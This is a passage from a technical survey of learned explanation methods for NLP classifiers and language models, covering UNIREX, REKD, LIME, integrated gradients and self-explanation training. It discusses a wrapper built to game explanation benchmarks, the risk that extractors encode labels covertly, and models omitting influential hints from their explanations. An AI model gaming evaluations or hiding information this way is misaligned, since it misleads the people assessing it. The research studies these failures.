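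REFER's rationales were also less faithful when the classifier was wrong, which is often when people most want an explanation. On e-SNLI, sufficiency was 0.049 for correct predictions and 0.157 for wrong ones. This may be partly because the training losses reward rationales that support the correct label, even when the task model predicts another.

### Training on the measures used for testing

UNIREX and REFER train on comprehensiveness and sufficiency and then report results on the same two metrics. High scores could mean that the task model relies on the marked words or that it has learned how to behave on masked text.

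*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows how much these two can differ. Hsia and her co-authors put an ordinary classifier inside a wrapper with a detector trained to recognise whether the input is a full text, a rationale on its own or a text with its rationale removed. For a full text, the wrapper returns the classifier's own prediction. For a rationale, it returns full confidence in the matching label, and for a text without its rationale, zero confidence in that label. On Movies, this raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.26 to 0.83 without changing the classifier's F1 score or the explanations of ordinary texts. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than LIME's 0.38 without the wrapper.

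Hsia and her co-authors built the wrapper to cheat, and UNIREX has no such detector. But its comprehensiveness loss rewards the model for low confidence on texts with missing words, and the model can achieve this by learning to recognize such texts. Others have proposed training on randomly masked texts to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs. That wouldn't have the same effect, because the model would still have to predict the correct label from the remaining words, whereas UNIREX's loss trains it to do badly on them.

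One of Chan and colleagues' experiments suggests that some of this happens. They trained the task model on SST to fit rationales made from random scores, which can't reflect how any model works. Comprehensiveness was 0.171, higher than the 0.119 of three-step integrated gradients on an ordinary classifier. It rose to 0.242 when the rationales instead marked the words that people had *not* marked. Presumably the task model had become more sensitive to missing words in general. Sufficiency got worse in both cases (0.327 and 0.357), so using the two measures together gives some protection. Fitting the task model to integrated gradients also worked better on both measures than fitting it to random or inverted marks, so the choice of words still matters.

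Chan and colleagues provide two results that could serve as replies. They applied models trained on SST to five other datasets without further training: Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews, hate speech, offensive speech and irony. With a separate extractor, comprehensiveness stayed higher than sufficiency on all five, whereas with integrated gradients it was lower on all five. The behaviour therefore isn't limited to the training texts. However, a model that had learned to react to gaps would presumably do so in new texts too, so this result doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

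They also ran a study in which five people guessed the model's prediction for 50 SST sentences with the rationale highlighted. The participants were right 84% of the time with UNIREX's rationales and 81% with human rationales. People who saw the sentences with no highlighting guessed the correct label 92% of the time, so it isn't clear that the highlights helped. In any case, such a study tests plausibility. A better reply would use a measure of faithfulness that played no part in training, such as the accuracy of Pruthi and colleagues' student classifiers on unmarked texts.

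### A different model to explain

The other objection is that UNIREX changes the model it explains. In the two-word example, suppose the extractor marks only "great" in a review with both words. Its comprehensiveness is 0, which is correct because the explanation is incomplete. An attribution method or a learned explainer could improve the score only by marking "superb" too. UNIREX can also keep the same explanation and train the task model to ignore "superb", which makes the explanation complete and raises its comprehensiveness to 1.

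The task loss counteracts this if the training data has enough reviews where "superb" is the only sign of praise. If such reviews are rare, the model may lose useful evidence with little effect on its average score.

This rules out UNIREX for anyone who needs to know why an existing classifier made a decision. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* makes the same objection to evaluations that retrain a model on masked text, since the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining.

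The objection is much weaker for a developer who is building a new classifier. People will then use the jointly trained model itself, and a model that relies on words people find relevant may be preferable to one that doesn't. UNIREX is like FRESH in this respect, but it loses less accuracy and offers a weaker guarantee, since its classifier reads the full text and may use any of it.

### REKD: a select-then-predict model as the teacher

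REKD (Rationale Extraction with Knowledge Distillation) addresses a different problem, the "chicken and egg" dependence between generator and predictor in a select-then-predict model. *Learn from A Rationalist* argues that this dependence does more harm when the two networks are small. A larger pair already trained on the task can teach a smaller pair which tokens to choose.

The generator gives each token one score for keeping it and one for dropping it. The program adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a temperature $\tau$ and turns them into two probabilities $S_i$. It keeps the token if keeping is more probable, and on the backward pass it uses the gradient of the probabilities in place of the missing gradient of the choice. For a text of $n$ tokens, the pair's own loss is

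$$L_{\text{RE}} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat y, y) + \lambda_{\text{select}}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i - pn\Bigr)^2,$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction, $y$ the correct label, $M_i$ is 1 for a kept token and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the share of tokens to keep. The smaller pair also learns from the larger one through

$$L_{\text{KD}} = \lambda_R \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(S_i^{\text{large}} \,\|\, S_i^{\text{small}}\bigr) + \tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\hat y_\tau^{\text{large}} \,\|\, \hat y_\tau^{\text{small}}\bigr),$$

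where the first term compares the selections and the second compares the predictions, softened by the same temperature. The total loss is $\alpha L_{\text{RE}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{KD}}$, with $\alpha = 0.3$ in the experiments.

The temperature falls from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the smaller pair's choices about which tokens to keep become firmer. If a token's score for keeping exceeds its score for dropping by 2, the probability of keeping it, without noise, rises from 0.60 to almost 1.

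Dai and Goebel tested this on IMDB with three sizes of BERT, keeping 10% of the tokens, and on two image datasets with three sizes of Vision Transformer, keeping 15% of the patches. They used the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Network | Full input | Select-then-predict alone | With REKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Base | 91.4 | 91.2 | – |
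| | Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| | Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Base | 98.4 | 96.4 | – |
| | Small | 98.1 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| | Tiny | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Base | 94.7 | 83.0 | – |
| | Small | 94.4 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| | Tiny | 90.3 | 64.5 | 77.7 |

The gains are large for images and modest for text, where the smaller pairs had lost little to begin with. On both image datasets, the small network with REKD beats the average of the base networks. However, its teacher was a better-than-average base model that scored 96.9 on CIFAR-10 and 84.8 on CIFAR-100, and the student came close to those scores without passing them.

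On IMDB, the smaller pairs even beat full-text classifiers of the same size. *Learn from A Rationalist* suggests that the larger pair's rationales contain patterns that the small classifiers failed to learn. The advantage may also come from training REKD's predictor on the larger pair's predictions, which the small classifiers were not trained on. A full-text classifier trained on those predictions would have been a fairer comparison.

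On CIFAR-10, Dai and Goebel separated the two parts of the distillation loss. Learning only the selections gave 96.7% for the small network and 93.0% for the tiny one, nearly as good as the full method. Learning only the predictions gave 70.2% and 65%, worse than training without a teacher. Setting $\alpha$ to 0, which removes the pair's own loss, gave 96.7% and 92.8%. This is close to what FRESH does, so once the labels come from a good extractor, joint training seems to add less than a point.

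### Labels from an extractor and labels from a score

A post-hoc score describes a model that read the whole text, whereas an extractor learns to choose tokens that are enough for its own predictor. An attribution method and an extractor can therefore produce different training labels even when both work well. For a review with "great" and "superb", integrated gradients gives each word 0.5, while an extractor limited to one word has to drop the other. A student that learned to select only "great" would correctly explain its own predictor, which never receives "superb", but would give an incomplete explanation of a full-text classifier that uses both words.

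Errors in the labels make L2E's explanations wrong, whereas they lower REKD's accuracy, as they do with FRESH. An extractor needs only one forward pass to produce each label, but the larger pair has to be trained first.

An extractor may have learned to encode the label in its choice of tokens, as L2X did with single pixels. *Learn from A Rationalist* acknowledges the risk of covert communication between generator and predictor, and argues that following a validated teacher leaves the student less freedom to invent a code. That seems right for new codes, but a student that copies the teacher's selections also copies any code they contain, which would raise its accuracy. Dai and Goebel measure rationale quality only by accuracy at a fixed length, so their results can't distinguish a better choice of evidence from a better copy of a code. An evaluator trained on random subsets, such as EVAL-X,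 could at least detect the crudest cases.

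## Language models trained to report which inputs influenced them

A user can ask a language model which parts of its input led to an answer. The reply is easy to read, but without special training it is often wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer attached. Removing the suggestion changed the model's answer to two thirds of the test questions, but without special training the model predicted a change for only 8.6%.

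Several groups have since trained language models to better report which inputs influenced them. The same model performs the task and explains its answers, and the training labels for its explanations come from either attribution scores or the measured effect of editing the input. Such a model might learn to report what its answers depend on, or it might learn only which words usually get high scores, as a separate explainer model like L2E could.

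### Attribution scores turned into replies

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) comes closest to the extractors in earlier sections. Doi and colleagues score each word by its comprehensiveness as a one-word rationale, which is the drop in the predicted label's probability when "REDACTED" replaces the word. This closely resembles Occlusion, one of L2E's teachers. They then build three kinds of training reply from the highest-scoring word. For "I hate waking up early", the model learns to name "hate", to copy the sentence with "hate" blanked out, or to write "I love waking up early", which should reverse the prediction. The model itself supplies the replacement word, here "love".

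They fine-tuned two sizes of Tulu-2, an instruction-following version of Llama 2, on 50,000 replies at a time, mixed with 10,000 examples of its original training data. For the explanation examples, the loss counted only the words of the explanation. To test a new explanation, they edited the text accordingly, gave the edited text to the model in a fresh session, and counted the explanation as faithful if the predicted label changed. The table shows the share of faithful explanations before and after training for tweet sentiment (Sentiment140), SNLI and AG News headlines.

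| Explanation | Model size | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 7B | .120 → .300 | .199 → .457 | .248 → .199 |
| | 13B | .140 → .255 | .177 → .299 | .185 → .281 |
| Blank out the word | 7B | .102 → .271 | .244 → .355 | .237 → .323 |
| | 13B | .110 → .204 | .317 → .306 | .149 → .265 |
| Edit to change the label | 7B | .173 → .241 | .076 → .170 | .087 → .249 |
| | 13B | .303 → .595 | .243 → .192 | .049 → .417 |

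Faithfulness rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Models trained on the correct class labels instead of explanations improved little or got worse, so the gain comes from the explanations.

A score of .300 is probably close to the maximum for naming one word. Sentiment140 has only two labels, so if blanking out some single word reverses the prediction, blanking out the word with the largest drop must reverse it too. With the 7B model, the teacher's choices reversed the prediction for only .342 of a sample of training texts, which means that no single word could reverse it in the other two thirds.

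The training also changed the classifiers. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but their table shows that training models to name words on AG News lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 53.2% for the 7B model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the 13B model. Such a model may explain its new predictions well, but the user wanted explanations of the original ones.

The ability to name words carried over to other settings. When Doi and colleagues let the models list any number of words for a tweet, the trained models still did better (.451 against .216 for the 7B model). The 13B model trained on tweets also gained .072 on SNLI and .044 on AG News. The other two kinds of explanation transferred poorly to new tasks.

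Doi and colleagues also report transfer from one kind of explanation to another, but some of this evidence rests on few replies. They exclude replies that break the format, and when the 13B model was trained to name words in tweets and then tested on blanking out a word, only 175 of its 5,000 attempts remained.

The researchers take the variety of words the models name as a sign that the models don't follow a fixed heuristic. For example, the trained model names words like "hate" and "love" in tweets, and "Iraq" and "Microsoft" in headlines. But an outside reader would probably guess the same words. A better control, which the researchers didn't run, would be to train a different model on the same labels.

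### Predicting the answer without the hint

Li and colleagues ran that control, using labels from an intervention instead of a score for every word. They take a question from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and attach a hint such as "The answer is B". They run the task model with and without the hint, then train an explainer to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the answer would be. They train the explainer with cross-entropy loss on the words of the correct report. The task model stays frozen, so when a model "explains itself" in this setup, a fine-tuned copy is explaining the original.

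They also trained explainers on activation patching, which replaces some of the task model's internal activations with those from another prompt and records how the output changes. The table gives the percentage of reports that were right about both the change and the resulting output.

| Model explained | Explainer | Hint removed | Activations replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 64.0 |
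| | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 48.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 41.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 8.1 | 3.2 |

Explaining each model was easier for a copy of that model than for the other model. Li and colleagues attribute this to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals in a way another model can't.

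The hint results have a simpler explanation. The explainer has to predict what Qwen would answer without the hint. A copy of Qwen can do this by answering the question itself, whereas Llama would have to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. The copy therefore has an advantage even without information about how Qwen processed the hint on that occasion.

Another of their experiments suggests that an explainer's similarity to the model it explains matters more than whether the two are the same model. They trained explainers to describe which inputs activate particular internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3-8B, a close relative, scored 77.0 out of 100, and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, a difference well within the margin of error. Qwen, which is less similar, scored 70.3. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 74.1 despite being much larger.

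### Detecting an influence and mentioning it

A model that can answer a direct question about a hint may still omit the hint when it explains its answer freely. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B separately for each of these two tasks. They inserted either a random word or a phrase such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into questions from two datasets and recorded whether the model's answer changed.

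Supervised training on yes-or-no labels taught the models to detect influential insertions. For random words, the correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when Cheah and colleagues asked the trained models to explain an answer, the models often gave generic replies that denied any influence.

Reinforcement learning worked better for free explanations. Write $\mathcal I$ for whether the insertion changed the answer and $\mathcal M$ for whether the explanation mentions it. The reward is

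$$r = \mathbf 1\{\mathcal M = \mathcal I\},$$

so the model gains by mentioning an influential insertion and by leaving out a harmless one. Half of the examples are influential, which means that always mentioning the insertion earns no more than never mentioning it. After this training, the correlation between influence and mention for random words was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. (For the biased phrases, the paper's text gives 0.664 and 0.607 in both experiments, so one pair may be a copying error.)

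The skill transferred to other question datasets but barely to other kinds of insertion. Llama trained on random words reached a correlation of 0.18 on biased phrases. Training on biased phrases didn't help with random words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer.

Cheah and colleagues also recorded each insertion's influence only once, on the untrained model, so the labels may become outdated if training changes which insertions matter. They acknowledge that the correlation could rise partly because the model's decisions move towards the old labels. They describe the final test as using the trained model's current decisions, but write in their limitations section that the evaluation uses the original model's decisions.

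### Causes that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects labels from behaviour that arises without a planted hint, because a planted hint gives away where the explainer should look. An AI agent searches a model's replies, mostly to real user prompts, for something unexpected. It then edits the prompt, samples new replies and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

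Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and train the model to judge such claims about its own replies. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by at most 15. They report substantial improvement on new cases, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints, which the training didn't include. They contrast this with a method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that gained 35 points with planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

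They also asked outside models to judge the claims. Claude Opus 4.8 did no better when given any of three tools that interpret the target model's activations than when given the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. This suggests that access to a model's internals is of limited use to an outside explainer that hasn't learned to connect them with behaviour, though it isn't a direct comparison with self-explanation.

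Karvonen and colleagues point out that judging claims saves little computation, because anyone who has thought of an edit can run the model on the edited input. A trained explainer would be more useful if it could name a cause that the user hadn't considered. Karvonen and colleagues also tried training models on open-ended explanations, but the results were weaker and mixed.

### Old labels and new behaviour

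An explainer that imitates its labels and one that reports its own behaviour give the same replies as long as the labels describe that behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, separate the two by letting the behaviour change while the labels stay fixed. They take explanation labels from a base model $M_0$ and train a copy $M$ on

$$\mathbb E\bigl[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\bigr)\bigr],$$

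where $e$ is the correct reply to a question $q$ about the effect of removing part of the input $x$, and $y$ is the model's ordinary answer. The second term keeps that answer close to the base model's, but some answers still change. The researchers then compare the trained model's explanations with its own new behaviour and with the old labels.

On MMLU questions with hints, Qwen3-8B's explanations matched its new behaviour 88% of the time and the old labels 78.5% of the time. Where the new behaviour and the old labels differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. That figure was 82% for judgements of personal conflicts described on Reddit and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. A fresh copy of the base model trained to explain the new behaviour matched it only 78.5% of the time, so the new behaviour wasn't simply easier to predict.

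Without the second term, the answers changed much more, and the explanations instead fitted the old model better than the new one. Training on explanations alone can therefore produce a model whose explanations describe how it behaved before training. This is a particular concern for methods that let the task model drift.

Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen on labels from Llama, although the correct explanations for the two models agree on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than Llama's, though the match fell from 88% to 69%. In another test, they taught Qwen answers to nonsense questions but gave it explanation labels only for real questions. Qwen then correctly explained its behaviour on the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time.

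The conditions for this effect remain unclear. When Guo and colleagues replaced some labels with wrong ones, the effect appeared if at least 70% of the labels were correct, but explanations of both old and new behaviour failed at 60%. So random errors don't always average out as they do for an ideal student trained with squared error. The success with Llama's labels is also hard to reconcile with a 70% threshold, and a separate experiment with learning rates gave evidence against their account.

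### What the model may be reporting

These results make it unlikely that the model is only imitating the labels, at least for hints. They don't show that the model has a record of how it reached its answer, because it could answer the question again without the hint and compare the two answers. Its explanations would then follow any change in its behaviour, which is what Guo and colleagues found.

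They offer some evidence from the model's activations. Replacing the activations at a given position had similar effects on the answer and the explanation (a correlation of 0.89, versus 0.53 for the model trained without the second term). But the explanation prompt contains the original question, so a model that simply answered the question again would use many of the same activations.

It is less clear whether the findings extend to attribution scores. Predicting its answer without a hint requires a model to consider one change to the input, whereas finding the most important word in a 13-word tweet requires comparing 13 changes. It might be easier for the model to learn which words usually matter. None of these studies tested this, but Guo and colleagues' design could be adapted to do so. One could train two copies of a model on the same word labels, while also teaching one to judge reviews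 by their numerical ratings and the other by their adjectives. Given "9/10, a great movie", the copies should name different words if they report their own behaviour, and the same word if they have only learned what the labels usually contain.

Errors in the teacher can also be used to test whether an explainer reports the model's behaviour or only predicts the teacher's scores. In the two-word example, blanking out one word at a time gives both "great" and "superb" a score of 0. An explainer that only predicts those scores would call neither word important, while one that reports the model's behaviour should report that removing both would change the label. An outside model trained on the same labels would be needed as a control, since it might infer this from the meaning of the words.

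To test whether a model's explanation draws on a record of its original processing or on a second attempt at the question, researchers would need an intervention that leaves no trace in the text. They could alter the model's activations while it answers, so that the answer changes, then restore them before asking for an explanation. A model that works out its explanation from the text alone could not identify what changed the answer.

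## What a learned explainer inherits from its teacher

A student gives similar scores to texts it can't tell apart, so it can average out only the errors that vary among those texts. It can remove random sampling error this way, along with part of the error that is fixed for each text but varies unpredictably between similar texts. LIME and integrated gradients also distort scores in ways that more sampling doesn't change, and the student learns these distortions when they take the same form across many texts.

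### The response to a missing word

LIME's scores depend on how the task model reacts to texts with words missing, although the model may never have trained on such texts. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) shows the consequence with a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To score a word, an explainer replaces it with the mask token and records the change in the classifier's output. The mask token never occurs in the training data, so the classifier's output for it, $f(\text{MASK})$, depends largely on the starting weights and the training settings.

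Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a classifier gives the one-word input "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive and "awful" 0.05. If $f(\text{MASK})$ is 0.5, subtracting it gives scores of 0.45 and −0.45. If training with another random seed makes $f(\text{MASK})$ 0.9, the scores become 0.05 and −0.85, even though both classifiers give each real word the same probability. Integrated gradients with the mask token as its baseline returns the same scores, because completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, and here there is only one word to attribute it to.

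An explainer trained on the second classifier learns that "great" barely matters. Training on more words doesn't help, because every label contains the same $f(\text{MASK})$. Averaging over many retrained classifiers would remove the influence of the random seed, but the result would no longer explain any single classifier.

Hase and his co-authors accept that the scores are correct, because the second classifier does react that way to the mask token. They object that people take a score to show what the model learned about a word, when part of the score comes from chance and from settings nobody meant to explain.

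In longer texts, LIME adds a classifier's reaction to missing words to every word's score. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) prove in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that, with enough masked copies, LIME's scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each, so one can treat the reaction to gaps as a separate model. If a classifier's probability falls by 0.02 for each missing word, regardless of the word, LIME adds 0.02 to every score. A word that would have scored −0.01 then scores +0.01, and under L2E's five-label scheme it would count as evidence for the prediction. The shift is the same in every text, so a student should learn all of it.

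How much a model's output changes depends on how the explainer removes words. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from SNLI and SST inputs in five ways and measured the accuracy of ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on what remained. Replacing tokens with the all-zero embedding lowered BERT's accuracy on SST by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with the mask token. Cutting tokens out of the text, as LIME usually does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention to them.

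They propose training the task model on masked texts too. For each training text, they add a copy that keeps the original label but has 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Like UNIREX, this remedy doesn't help with a classifier already in use.

Retraining the models with masked texts also narrowed the gap between the two teachers, LIME and integrated gradients. On ordinary BERT models, LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all five datasets in the main results, with 82.2 against 34.0 on SNLI. On the retrained models, the SNLI scores were 75.3 and 43.2, and LIME's lead shrank by 31% to 48% across the five datasets. Some of LIME's success in deletion tests therefore seems to come from how ordinary classifiers react to unfamiliar text, but not all of it, because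 LIME still led on all five.

### LIME's proximity weight and linear fit

LIME's scores settle down as the number of masked copies grows, but the values they settle on depend on its settings. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the scores from 100 runs with 5,000 copies each clustered around the values their theory predicts for a Yelp review of 35 distinct words. (The number of copies their theorem asks for is far larger, since it grows with the ninth power of the number of words.)

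The most important setting is the bandwidth $\nu$, which controls how fast the proximity weight falls. If a fraction $t$ of the distinct words is missing, the copy has the weight

$$\psi(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

At the default bandwidth of $\nu = 0.25$, a copy missing half its words has a weight of 0.50, and one missing four fifths has a weight of 0.09. At $\nu = 0.1$, a copy missing half its words has a weight of only 0.01. A smaller bandwidth therefore makes the explanation reflect the effect of removing a few words rather than many.

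LIME can give the same word a positive or negative score depending on the bandwidth. In one review, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and call the default unsatisfactory in many respects. A student trained on explanations computed at 0.1 would presumably learn to count "came" against the label, while one trained on explanations computed at the default would learn to count it in favour, and more training texts would only make each student more confident.

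The linear fit causes a different distortion, because one score per word can't express how words work together. For example, suppose a review of ten distinct words includes "great" and "superb", and three classifiers use only those two words. The first outputs 1 if either word is present, the second adds half a point for each, and the third outputs 1 only if both are present. All three output 1 for the full review and 0 when both words are removed. The LIME scores in the table come from Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, with no limit on the number of scored words.

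| Classifier | Effect of deleting only "great" | Integrated gradients or Shapley score | LIME, default bandwidth | LIME, very large bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Each word adds half | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both words are needed | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

At the default bandwidth, LIME at least ranks the classifiers correctly, because copies with few deletions get more weight. With a very large bandwidth, it can hardly distinguish them. A regression student can reproduce either column but cannot correct it.

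Mardaoui and Garreau conclude that LIME does give meaningful explanations for simple models. If the output depends only on whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word a score of 0. For a linear model on weighted word counts, it returns roughly 1.36 times each word's true contribution, so the order of the words doesn't change.

### The baseline of integrated gradients

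Integrated gradients measures a word's contribution relative to a baseline input, and the baseline may itself contain information the model uses. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, then $x_i - \bar{x}_i = 0$, and blood sugar gets no credit for a prediction of high risk. Similarly, a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels in an image, even when they make up the object the network recognised.

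The choice of baseline matters for text even though a word's embedding rarely equals the baseline exactly, because the scores must add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$. Researchers have used all-zero embeddings, padding tokens and mask tokens as baselines. Suppose a classifier gives a text of pure padding a 0.9 probability of being positive. The word scores then sum to only 0.07 for a review at 0.97, but to −0.87 for a review at 0.03. An extractor trained on these scores would learn to give much less weight to praise than to criticism.

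If every label uses the same baseline, no number of training texts removes its influence. One can instead average over many baselines, as a method called expected gradients does. It draws a random baseline $\bar{x}$ and a random point $\alpha$ on the path, and averages

$$(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,\frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}$$

over the draws. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) notes that this converges more slowly than integrated gradients with one baseline.

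Covert and colleagues' analysis suggests that a learned explainer could avoid the need for many random baseline draws per explanation, because a student could learn the average from training labels that each use only a few draws. This is only an inference from the theory. Someone must also still choose which distribution the baselines come from, such as other training texts or random noise, and the student inherits that choice.

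Testing doesn't settle which baseline is best. In the same article's image experiments, baselines drawn from training images or uniform noise did well when the test removed the highest-scoring pixels. A blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Each test has its own definition of "missing" and may favour baselines that share it, just as deletion tests may favour LIME.

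### Models that share their scores

In the table above, integrated gradients returns 0.50 for all three classifiers, although deleting "great" affects each one differently. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much broader result of this kind for every method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-based scores) have both properties.

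Suppose a user sees only the scores and must decide between two claims about the model near the input, for example that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers it. The user needs a decision rule that is often right whichever claim is true, for every model that fits that claim. A coin flip is right half the time in both cases. For a rich enough class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee better accuracy than a coin flip.

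Two models with one feature, $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, show why. Both output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both. At the input, however, the first has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of −1, so the plain gradient distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that complete and linear methods are often less reliable than the gradient for questions about behaviour near the input.

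The theorem applies to text only with some care, because it assumes features that can vary over an interval. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. The three classifiers show that the ambiguity also exists for deletions, but the theorem doesn't show how common it is in real text classifiers. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average over models, not only in the worst case, in a theoretical analysis of polynomials and in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images.

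*Sum-of-Parts* proves that one score per feature fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while scores for groups of features can succeed. It objects that the theorem makes this failure look like a problem with complex functions. In the example, a group score of 1 for "great" and "superb" together would at least be correct for all three classifiers.

Training a student on more reviews can't resolve the ambiguity, even though the training set may contain the missing information. In a review that has "great" but not "superb", the score for "great" is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on which of the three classifiers is being explained. A student learns its classifier's score for such reviews and 0.5 for reviews with both words, because those are its labels.

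Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. To find out what happens when a word is removed, one deletes it and runs the model. This also suggests using the measured effect as a better training label. AT2 and the language models that predict the effect of removing a hint are trained this way, so their labels measure a specified effect, although masked inputs can still be unfamiliar to the task model.

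### Is the teacher an upper bound?

Schwarzenberg and colleagues write that the evidence and guarantees for a learned explainer's faithfulness are "upper-bound by the faithfulness of the expensive explainer". This bound applies to the evidence and guarantees, not to the student's faithfulness itself. If it did limit the student's faithfulness, L2E's student, which clearly outperformed Kernel SHAP on SST, would be a counterexample.

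A student explainer's closeness to its teacher cannot by itself guarantee a smaller error than the teacher's own. Suppose a perfectly faithful score for a word would be 0.5 and the teacher's score is 0.7. A student within 0.05 of the teacher could return 0.65, which is better than the teacher's score, or 0.75, which is worse, so closeness guarantees only that the student's error is at most 0.25. Even a student that matched the teacher exactly would have the teacher's error of 0.2.

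Whether a real student outperforms its teacher depends on the kind of error the teacher makes. Noisy teachers are the easiest to outperform, because the student learns from the average of many noisy runs but is compared with only one. But students can also outperform teachers that draw no random samples. On News, L2E's students of Occlusion and Gradient produced much larger average log-odds drops than their teachers, and the margins around those averages don't overlap.

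A simple model explains how this can happen. Take a group of texts that the student can't tell apart, all containing the same word. Let $t$ be the faithful score, which varies within the group with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The teacher returns $t + b + q$, where $b$ is an error common to the whole group and $q$ is a quirk that averages zero over the group, with variance $\sigma_q^2$. A student that minimises squared error predicts the group's average label, so the mean squared errors are

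$$\text{teacher: } b^2 + \sigma_q^2, \qquad\qquad \text{student: } b^2 + \sigma_t^2 .$$

The student's error includes all of the shared error $b$. The student is more accurate than the teacher exactly when the quirks vary more than the faithful scores do. With $b = 0.1$, $\sigma_q = 0.3$ and $\sigma_t = 0.1$, the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student's is 0.02. If $\sigma_t$ increases to 0.4, the student's error rises to 0.17.

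The upper bound is therefore a tendency. It should hold best for good teachers, which have few quirks to remove, and for students that can tell texts apart well enough to copy the teacher closely. *Learning to Explain* provides some evidence for this by reporting how often the task model predicted the same label from the student's words as from the teacher's. The figure was 97% for LIME on News, where student and teacher were about equally faithful, but only 51% for Kernel SHAP on SST, where the student was far better. With two classes, 51% is roughly chance level.

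(All of this supposes that a single faithful score exists. The three classifiers make that doubtful, but the argument works for any definition one settles on, such as the effect of deleting the word.)

### Errors the student adds

The term $\sigma_t^2$ is the error that smoothing introduces. When a word plays an unusual role in one text and the student fails to detect it, the student outputs the word's typical score, as may have happened with "tormented".

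Discretising the labels loses more information. At LIME's default bandwidth, "great" scores 0.35, 0.50 or 0.65 under the three classifiers. L2E's rule turns all three scores into "high positive", which removes the only trace of the difference between the classifiers before training starts.

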